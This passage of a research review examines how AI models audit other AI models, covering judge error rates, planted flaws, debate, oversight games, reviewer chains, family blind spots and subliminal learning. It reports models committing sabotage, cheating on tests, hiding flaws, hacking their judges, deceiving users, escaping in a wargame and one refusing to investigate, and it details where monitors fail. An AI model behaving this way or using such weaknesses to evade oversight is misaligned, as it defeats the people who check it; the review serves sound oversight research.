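However, the formula gives an accurate estimate only if the error rates put into it are accurate. If the company believed the false-alarm rate was 4% when it was 5%, it would estimate that 2.3% of runs were bad, more than twice the true figure. This matters much less when misconduct is common. If 20% of runs were bad, the same mistake would give an estimate of 21%.

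When misconduct is rare, having people check a random sample of the flags gives a safer estimate. If they read 300 of the 5,750 flags, they should find about 42 real cases, which implies about 800 among all the flags. Dividing 800 by the 80% detection rate gives an estimated total of 1,000 cases, including those the auditor missed. This method doesn't rely on the false-alarm rate, but it still needs a detection rate measured on similar misconduct.

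How much a missed case matters depends on what the company uses the judge for. Before releasing a model, it may need only one convincing example of sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues found clear sabotage even by models that committed it in fewer than 1% of their responses on ordinary users' coding tasks. If a model commits sabotage in ten sessions and the judge has an independent 80% chance of catching each, it will almost certainly catch at least one. But a judge's mistakes are seldom independent, and one that doesn't recognise a particular kind of sabotage may miss it in all ten sessions. When an agent is doing real work, each missed case can do damage, even if the judge catches the other nine.

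### Planted flaws and natural ones

Most of these detection rates come from flaws that researchers planted in models, and the planting doesn't always work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller *AuditBench* models, which use Qwen3-14B instead of Llama. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model. Only seven passed, so an auditor that finds nothing in one of the other six may be right. *AuditBench* reports that all the larger models, which it used for its main results, show their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama, but it didn't apply the same test.

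Planted flaws may also be too easy to find. Training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves a small, readable trace in its internal activity, while a flaw from ordinary training may be more spread out. To test something closer to a natural flaw, Shenoy and colleagues trained their add-on on a model that already had a planted behaviour. The add-on never learned to report that behaviour. The model then described it in 8% to 10% of its answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the researchers planted the behaviour afterwards. A model's successor could inherit a flaw in the same way, as part of what its developers consider normal.

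Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also replied to Marks, worries that test models will differ from the most dangerous models. He points out that current models don't reliably hide secret aims, so they are easy to catch by provoking bad behaviour. He doesn't expect that to work on the models that concern him most. A tool that scores well on today's test models could therefore fail on those. Marks agrees that good test models are hard to build.

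But planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. The models in *AuditBench* were trained not to confess, while o3 wrote down exactly how it was cheating. The detection rate for one kind of flaw therefore can't simply be used as an estimate for the other.

*How good are slop vestigators* tested AI agents on a real incident, which gives some idea of how they handle misconduct that nobody planted. OpenAI's agents had turned an obscure German wiki into a message board, and people had already investigated and published a report. The test gave AI agents records from the wiki, without the report's analysis, and up to two hours to work out what had happened. Claude Fable 5.1 then graded each agent's report on how many of 38 findings from the human investigation it covered and how well its summary conveyed the main story.

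Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average score of 51.5%, although it handed over to Opus 4.8 partway through all its two-hour runs. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 48.6%, up from 29% when it had only ten minutes. Fable 5.1 refused to investigate. Agents got no credit for findings they only half explained, so these scores aren't simply the share of findings they recovered. The 3,000-word limit also held some agents back. GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.4%, but covered 6 percentage points more of the findings when the researchers let it write 5,000 words, which suggests that it had uncovered facts and left them out of the shorter report.

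The human report may contain mistakes or omissions, so it is a less certain standard than a planted flaw. The agents also received a fixed set of records. One reader pointed out that much of the difficulty in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was noticing that the first set of data was incomplete and asking for more.

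## Can a weaker model judge a stronger one?

A weaker model can judge a stronger one well if it can break the work into facts it can check, but does much worse if it has to rely on its overall impression. This matters whenever a model's predecessor reviews it, because the predecessor is usually weaker. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, code and games, where researchers know the right answer.

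### Checking can be easier than producing

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses a conference timetable to explain how someone can verify a claim without being able to produce it or see how a model produced it. A timetable for a large conference is hard to write because moving one speaker can upset several other sessions. Checking a finished timetable is much easier, since it only takes comparing each entry with the list of speakers and rooms.

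Another example is multiplying two large matrices, or grids of numbers. With the usual method, multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 grids takes a billion small multiplications. A checker can instead multiply a random column of zeros and ones by the second grid and then by the first, and see whether the result matches the proposed answer multiplied by the same column. This takes about 3 million multiplications. A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one check, and at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five checks with new random columns. This guarantee holds however clever the producer is, provided it can't predict the random numbers.

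However, extra checks give the checker more chances to make a mistake. A checker that gets each check right 98% of the time will get all 20 checks right only 67% of the time. If it rejects the work whenever a check fails, it could reject up to a third of correct answers.

Language models also tend to be better at verifying facts than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this to how people find it easier to pick a name from a list than to recall it. Judging a statement true or false takes a single choice, while writing an answer takes a long series of them, any of which can go wrong.

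An audit contains both easy and hard checks. In the fictional bookkeeping test, Model A can find the double payment by matching payments to invoices, even if Model B is far more capable. But suppose B advises the firm to open a second office, and A has to decide whether the advice is honest and sound. A has no list to compare it with, so it may have to work out what good advice would be, which is about as hard as producing the advice.

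### Advantages that don't depend on capability

A reviewer can also have more to work with than the model it reviews had. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains why even a model checking its own work can improve it. The checker can compare several attempts, check one claim at a time, look up the source for a disputed figure, and use a list of lessons from earlier failures.

For example, A could have B close the same month's books five times. If four totals agree and the fifth differs by the amount of one invoice, A can check that invoice. B couldn't see this discrepancy during any single run, because each run produced only one total. But the comparison helps only if B's mistakes vary between runs. If B hides the double payment every time, all five totals will agree.

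Access to the target's reasoning can help even a very small reviewer. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had one model sell a used car to another. The seller had information that the transmission was failing and instructions not to disclose it. A monitor with 2 billion parameters read the seller's reasoning and messages and warned the buyer when it detected concealment. One of the sellers it monitored had 235 billion parameters.

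Buyers walked away from the sale more often when they had the monitor. However, weaker buyers often accepted a bad deal even after a warning, because they couldn't turn the warning into a reasonable counter-offer. Spotting the concealment in the seller's writing took little capability, but acting on it took more. The researchers checked by hand only the alerts that the monitor raised, so they don't know how much concealment it missed. The monitor also depended on the seller writing out what it was hiding.

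Rewinding the conversation and reading B's internal activity can also reveal more evidence, but A still has to recognise what that evidence means. The agent in *AuditBench* sometimes failed to do this.

### When the reviewer follows the target

Reading a stronger model's answer can make a reviewer less likely to notice a mistake in it. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) tested 48 pairs of open models on mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning. One model answered each question, and the other read the answer and kept or corrected it.

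When the weaker model was the reviewer, its corrections made the answers significantly less accurate in 22 of the 48 pairs and more accurate in only 8. These drops were more common when the models were far apart in ability, occurring in 10 of the 13 pairs whose own scores differed by at least 14 points, compared with 12 of the 35 closer pairs. In the worst case, a small Llama model's corrections lowered a Qwen model's accuracy on code by 12 points.

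The reviewers often abandoned correct answers. On questions that the weaker model could solve alone and the stronger one got wrong, the final answer was right only 17% of the time. Stronger reviewers did this too, though less often. For example, one question was equivalent to counting the primes up to 31. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 11 on its own. After reading another model's solution, which stopped at 29, it copied the incomplete list and answered 10.

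Zhang and Shrestha found that choosing between two independent answers was on average 2.7 points more accurate than having the weaker model review the stronger one's answer. Asking the reviewer to commit to its own answer first didn't make that answer independent if the other model's solution was already in the prompt. These results suggest having the weaker model solve the task in a separate session before it sees the stronger model's work, then comparing the two. The figures don't carry over directly to audits, because the models were fairly small, had extended reasoning switched off, and rewrote answers instead of scoring them.

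The risk is greater when a model has been trained to satisfy its judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with a judge's approval as the only reward. In one case, the judge was about three times the size of the model being trained. Over 150 training steps, the judge went from accepting 62% of the model's answers to accepting practically all of them, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 2%.

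With a better judge, of 7 billion parameters, the same model's accuracy was still 33% at the end, although the judge's acceptance rate had risen from 47% to 58%. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, the judges that were best at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled least. This suggests that a judge's quality may matter more than how much stronger it is than the target, but Wang couldn't separate the two with so few pairings. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, so being stronger than the target is not enough to make a judge reliable. A developer that used Model A to reward Model B during training would do better to audit Model B with a different judge.

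### Four oversight games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes with the capability gap. They had language models play four games in which one side, the *Guard*, tries to catch or contain the other, *Houdini*. They then rated each model separately in the two roles.

The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is *E*_G and Houdini's is *E*_H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

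*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G) / 400))

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. A Guard rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues measured general capability with a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise steadily, then level off once there is nothing left to learn. A simple counting game followed this pattern. In the oversight games, they fitted lines to see how much each side gained from extra general capability.

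| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must choose the right side after two models argue | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector must spot a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, saboteurs faster | 10.0% |
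| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Monitors improve, the escaping AI hardly does | 9.4% |

At this gap, the figure for Debate is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing. The figures for the other three games are much lower, so oversight in those games is unlikely to succeed.

The researchers calculated these percentages from their fitted lines rather than measuring them directly. They used a gap of 400 points in general capability and assumed that developers could bridge it with the best number of intermediate models. Their blog post, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, gives the tested models general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so a gap of 400 points is wider than any in the experiments. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest saboteurs won only about half their games against the weakest inspectors, so the 10% comes from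 extending the lines beyond the tested models.

Backdoor Code also casts some doubt on the idea that a weaker model will miss a deception it could not have devised. More capable saboteurs won more often mainly because their altered programs were more likely to work. Among programs that worked, the inspector was no more likely to miss faults planted by more capable models. However, the faults were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people. The models in all four games were also playing a role, so the results may not apply to a model that has learned to deceive.

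Judging by these games, the kind of task seems to matter as much as the size of the capability gap. Oversight works best where the Guard starts with an advantage and gains more from extra capability than Houdini does. A developer planning an audit would want to know which game most resembles the misconduct it is looking for.

### Chains of reviewers

If a trusted model is too weak to review a much stronger one directly, developers can try to get there in stages. The trusted model reviews a slightly stronger one. If that model passes, it reviews the next. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. A company also does this when each generation of its models audits its successor.

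Suppose developers want to trust a model 800 points more capable than Model A. They can have A review it directly or build intermediate models. The table applies the Elo formula to two imaginary games. In both, each extra point of general capability adds one point to a model's rating, whether it is the reviewer or the target. A reviewer as capable as its target has a 600-point advantage in the first game and none in the second.

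| Steps | Gap at each step | Success per step, with advantage | Success of whole chain | Success per step, no advantage | Success of whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 24% | 24% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 400 | 76% | 58% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 91% | 68% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 95% | 65% | 36% | 0.03% |

Every step has to succeed, so the whole chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Smaller steps make each review easier but require more reviews. When the task favours the reviewer, adding steps helps up to about four, after which the risk from extra reviews outweighs the benefit of smaller steps. When the task doesn't favour the reviewer, dividing the gap between the models into smaller steps lowers the chance of success.

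Engels and colleagues found the same pattern in general. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where Guards gain more from capability than Houdinis do, the best number of steps rises as the gap grows. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for mid-sized gaps, but one is best when the gap is large. Even the best chain in the table fails about a third of the time.

Small risks also add up over many generations. If each review has a chance *r* of wrongly passing a bad model, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass in *n* steps is:

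1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If each review has a 5% risk of being wrong, the chance that at least one of ten reviews is wrong is about 40%. Keeping that chance down to 5% would require a risk of only about 0.5% per review. At 5% per review, the chance that every review has been right falls below half at the 14th generation.

Real reviews are unlikely to be independent, because related models may share blind spots. If one weakness causes all the mistakes, the chance of any mistake could be well below 40%, but several bad models might pass in a row.

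A single wrong pass can undermine every later review. Developers trust Model B's verdict on its successor, Model C, because Model A found B trustworthy. If A was wrong about B, the 5% risk, which holds only for a sound reviewer, no longer applies to B's review of C. B might miss a flaw it shares with C, or deliberately hide it. C would then review Model D, and D's good result would also depend on A's mistake. Developers could not tell this chain of reviews from a sound one by the results alone, because every model passes in both.

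Developers can guard against this by having A or a human team review C as well. This review doesn't depend on B, but A is further behind C than B is, so A is more likely to miss something. The more reliable solution is to improve each review by replacing part of the judgement with exact checks or giving the judge help from a stronger model.

### Formal checks

Zhou and colleagues tested whether exact checks could stop a judge's accuracy from falling as its targets became more capable. In their FORMALJUDGE system, described earlier, a logic program computes the verdict, so the judge model only answers narrow questions, such as whether a file exists.

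Zhou and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each model judged agents of all four sizes, which gave 16 pairings. For each agent size, there were 200 transcripts in which the agent deceived its user, for example by inventing a result after failing at a task, and 200 in which it didn't.

Ordinary judges were right 78% to 85% of the time about the smallest agents but only 62% to 71% about the largest. With formal checks, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96% for agents of every size. The smallest judge was more than 90% accurate even on agents ten times its size, so the formal checks removed most of the effect of the capability gap.

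In a related test with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, giving it the transcript as organised data raised its accuracy on deception by only 8 to 9 points, while the full system raised it by 24 to 31. The judge could often find the individual facts but failed to combine them correctly.

The same study offers some evidence about deceptions a weaker model could not have devised. Elaborate deceptions were easier to detect than simple omissions because they left more traces. A reviewer may therefore have more trouble with a target that leaves something out than with one that invents a complicated story.

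But formal checks work only for rules that someone can write down. The rule "Every payment must match exactly one invoice" would catch Model B's double payment however B described it, but no similar rule can decide whether B's business advice is honest. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the models that turn instructions into rules and extract the facts. On two other benchmarks, which covered safety and users' requirements, the system reached only 64% to 84% even with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. These figures, like the study's earlier result, measure agreement with other AI models, not with people.

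### Learning from a weaker teacher

Early research on weak supervisors focused more on training than on auditing. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models could outperform the weaker models rather than just copy their mistakes. A strong model may already have most of the relevant ability, so imperfect labels can be enough to show it what the task is.

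Later work found limits to this. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the quality of the weak teacher is one of the main constraints, and training too long on its labels makes the strong model copy its errors. Coffey and colleagues also cite experiments by Yang and colleagues in which strong models behaved well in areas their weak supervisors could assess but not in areas they couldn't. This pattern became more common as the capability gap grew.

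A weak model that succeeds as a teacher may still be unreliable as a judge. In training, a strong student can make up for some of its teacher's mistakes, but in an audit the judge's mistakes directly affect the verdict. A developer could use the weaker model's labels to train a stronger judge, but that judge would probably be closely related to the new model.

A weaker model can also help repair a stronger one. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores higher on a broad index of capability. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety scores and a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

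This was possible because Sonnet 5 had benchmarks that showed whether each attempt had worked, so it didn't have to recognise an unfamiliar fault by itself. Anthropic notes that some faults are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Anthropic also found attempts to cheat, such as taking the answers to a test, in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from the wider project, so even a model from a trusted generation needs supervision.

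### Debate before a weaker judge

Another way to help a weak judge is to have a strong model argue against the answer under review. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared three arrangements on nine sets of questions. The judge answered alone, questioned one stronger model that argued for one answer, or listened to two stronger models argue for opposite answers.

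Debate always worked better than a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. When advisers chose which answer to argue for, they convinced the judge as easily when they chose the wrong one as when they chose the right one. Compared with the judge working alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks it helped little or not at all. Debate therefore helped mainly by giving the judge access to information, which an auditor reading a full transcript may already have.

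Newer models have had more success without hidden information. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem. A second copy of the model then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table compares the judge's score after hearing from both copies with its score after hearing only from the proposer. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

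| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
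| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The Claude pair is especially relevant because Opus 4.5 was the predecessor of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 could solve fewer than half as many of the problems as Opus 4.6, but a critic made it much better at judging the solutions.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic claimed. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism without testing it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a follow-up post, describes this as a minimum capability that the judge must reach. One criticism provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

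In the third arrangement, the weaker model judges the strong one while the strong one is being trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) call this a natural way for AI development to proceed, with each generation judging the next. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers, and its accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell.

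With a critic trained alongside it, the model reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Avoiding the later decline may be more valuable than the extra 2 points, because on a task without known answers a developer couldn't tell when to stop training before accuracy fell.

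When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the model more quickly learned to fool it. Letting the model reply to the critic made up for much of the loss, whereas Elasky and colleagues found that extra rounds added nothing. This may be because Elasky and colleagues only tested existing models, while Kenton and colleagues' models were learning to exploit the judge.

The critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was wrong. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Late in training, the critic also rarely said that an answer was right, even when instructed to.

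In an audit, a second copy of Model B could criticise the first copy's bookkeeping while Model A judged. The critic would have the skill to find errors that A would miss, and A would only have to check the entries the critic pointed to. But this works only if the critic tries to find errors. In these experiments, the researchers rewarded the critic for winning or instructed it to assess the answer, and no experiment tested a critic that had a reason not to report errors.

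## Do models from the same family share blind spots?

A capable reviewer that does its best can still miss a fault it shares. Suppose Model B makes a double payment and doesn't report it because next month's accounts will correct the error. If Model A also leaves such errors unreported, it will treat B's omission as normal practice and clear the transcript. This failure is unintentional, so it is a different problem from a reviewer deliberately hiding what it finds.

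Shared mistakes also limit how much a second reviewer helps. Say two reviewers each miss 20% of the misconduct, and a case counts as caught if either of them flags it. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If they miss exactly the same cases, the figure stays at 20% and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, if each reviewer misses a share *m* of cases, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), the share that both miss is:

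*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers miss 12%, three times as many as if their errors were independent.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced CAPA, a measure that removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. CAPA has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but its expected chance agreement is how often two models with those accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated.

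If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, then by chance both would be right on 64% and pick the same wrong option on 1.3%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.653. If they actually give the same answer 80% of the time, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigned to each option.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark 39 models on 8,707 questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to the judge, and the judge marked the written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model had been more accurate on the multiple-choice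 version, by 51% to 41%.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, and it tended to be weaker for the larger judges. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, but a causal link is plausible because a judge without an answer key relies on its own knowledge, so it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

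A judge's own errors can distort its marks in both directions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to mark other models. Models less accurate than the judge got too much credit, especially those from the same developer as the judge. More accurate models got too little, because the judge marked down correct answers it didn't know. A predecessor is usually less accurate than its successor, so it could underrate the successor's knowledge overall and still mark their shared errors as correct.

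Both studies also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the increase. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on a 71-model leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Sharing a developer raised that rate by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, sharing a developer added about 7 points.

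### Do judges favour their own family?

A judge may also prefer a text because the judge, or a related model, wrote it. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked this *self-preference* to self-recognition. They found that language models could pick out their own summaries more often than chance, and that models trained to do this better favoured their own summaries more.

However, a high score for a relative may be deserved. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated the two explanations using four families of open models. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families, but never their own answers. The table shows how often each family's answers won when the judge came from the same family, counting ties as half, and how that figure differs from two possible baselines:

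| Family | Wins with its own family's judge | Difference from that judge's average for the other families | Difference from the other judges' average for this family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | +16.0 points | +7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | +5.7 points | +8.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | +5.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | −0.4 points | +7.6 points |

The first baseline mixes bias with quality. It makes the Qwen judge look very biased and the Yi judge look fair, but Qwen wrote the best answers overall and Yi the worst. The second baseline keeps the answers the same and changes the judge, and by that measure all four judges favour related models. The effect didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues took human preferences into account.

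Familiarity may explain much of judges' preference for answers from models in their own family. Each word of these answers was about twice as predictable to the judge as a word from another family's answer, and adjusting for this reduced the preference by 61%. A judge can therefore favour a related model's answer without recognising which model wrote it.

A developer could test a predecessor in a similar way. Suppose Model A flags 5% of Model B's transcripts and an outside judge flags 9% of the same set. If A and the outside judge flag equal shares of an unrelated model's transcripts, A may be lenient towards B in particular. But this method only compares the judges with each other, so it won't reveal a blind spot they share.

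### Anthropic's test

Anthropic tested judges for favouritism in its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview. A weaker, Haiku-class model produced transcripts of an agent at work. In some, the agent did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The researchers changed only the stated author, telling each judge that either Claude or another company's model had written the transcript, and compared the scores.

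| Judge | Extra leniency when told that Claude was the author |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, and greater when its instructions reminded it that it was Claude |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four versions of the test |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale |
| An earlier version of Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero |

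This is reassuring about Opus 4.6, which reviewed Mythos Preview, and about Mythos Preview as a reviewer of itself. The quality of the transcripts can't explain the differences, because the judges saw the same text under both names. But the test measures only the effect of naming the author, not whether a judge would recognise an unlabelled transcript or favour a familiar style. If Opus 4.6 overlooks a certain kind of misleading summary, it will do so under either name, and the test will show no bias.

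Studies of other judges have mixed results. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five of six judges favoured their own answers, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no preference. An earlier study found that Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured its own answers on programming but did the reverse on medicine. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of self-preference among leading models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges of answers about images and found that an older model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, tended to favour its successors' answers.

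### Checking a developer's models with its own judges

A developer's own judge can still provide useful evidence when it finds fault with the developer's models. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue that a model should at least satisfy its developer's published rules when the developer's own model is the judge. They turned rules from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into 2,360 test prompts. When each developer's own model was the judge, Anthropic's models followed the company's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The three sets of rules differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable.

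Scores averaged over judges from all three developers were similar, which suggests that favouritism had little effect on the totals. But the judges could agree and still be wrong. Under one of OpenAI's rules, a model should help prevent imminent harm but give only general advice and a disclaimer. The judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule, which the judges applied too literally. Replacing one developer's judge with another's wouldn't have corrected this.

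### How a flaw reaches the next generation

A predecessor can pass a flaw to its successor by writing some of the successor's training data or grading its answers during training. Anthropic says the training data for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, included text generated by other models.

Suppose Model A writes thousands of sample conversations for training Model B, and in some of them a bookkeeper doesn't mention an error that will correct itself. B learns this habit. During training, A also grades B's answers and gives full marks to those that omit such errors, which strengthens the habit. Then A audits B and finds nothing wrong. The developer now has three apparently separate signs that B is honest (clean training data, high marks and a clean audit), but all three depend on A's standard of honesty.

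A model also learns less from a grader that resembles it. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The strong model improved more on tasks where its mistakes differed from the weaker model's, even after the researchers accounted for the difference in accuracy.

Flaws can also persist after their source is gone. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one agent repeatedly rewrote another. Some test tasks used websites whose security certificates no outside authority had confirmed. To complete them, the first agent added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. A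 person could find and delete that written instruction, but a habit learned through training is much harder to locate.

### Subliminal learning

Reading the training data may not be enough to stop a flaw from spreading. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pass on a trait through data that has nothing to do with it, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

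1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones. Their theoretical explanation is that if two models start with the same internal settings, training one to imitate the other's output moves it towards the other, including in ways unrelated to that output. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the signal seems to come from the rare points in the data where teachers with different traits would choose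 different next words or numbers, and hiding those points from the student removes most of the effect.

Later experiments extended the finding to abilities. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to general instructions, and a student from the same base model got better at counting letters, though it remained much worse than the teacher. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as the 9.3% scored by a student whose teacher had no special training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

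However, a shared starting model may not be strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small models and counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students in the probability of naming the animal |
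|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting settings, but training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting settings and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect is therefore usually much weaker between unrelated models, but it doesn't always disappear. In a second set of experiments, the student wrote the text and the teacher graded it by giving its own probabilities for each next word. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model. This setup is closer to what happens when a predecessor grades its successor during training, although a judge that returns one score per answer provides far less information.

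These results may not apply to the way companies train large models. Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile side effect of LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their tests, it vanished when they trained the whole model and usually faded when they changed the system prompt. Tang and colleagues did find it after training a whole model, but that model was very small. Also, most of this research concerns harmless preferences.

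The risk to a successor probably depends on which base model it was trained from. If Model B was trained from the same base model as A, A's traits could spread to it through data that looks harmless. If the company trained a new base model for B, most of the evidence suggests that this effect would be much weaker. In either case, B could learn A's flaws from data that openly shows them.

### Would another developer's model help?

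Some evidence supports adding a reviewer from another company as a remedy. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second judge checked the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B, which could be misled by irrelevant cues. When the cue was a false appeal to authority, a checker from the same family raised accuracy only from 66.5% to 74%. GPT-4o did better than the related checker on three of the four biases tested. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of judge and prompt to label products for online shops, errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

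But the advantage can disappear among the strongest models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested six leading judges and five small open ones on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Three of the leading judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The table shows what the measured correlations would mean for two reviewers that each miss 20% of misconduct:

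| Pair of reviewers | Correlation between errors | Cases that both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 0 | 4.0% |
| A leading model and a small open one | 0.07 | 5.1% |
| Two Gemini models | 0.40 | 10.4% |
| Leading models from different developers | 0.42 | 10.7% |
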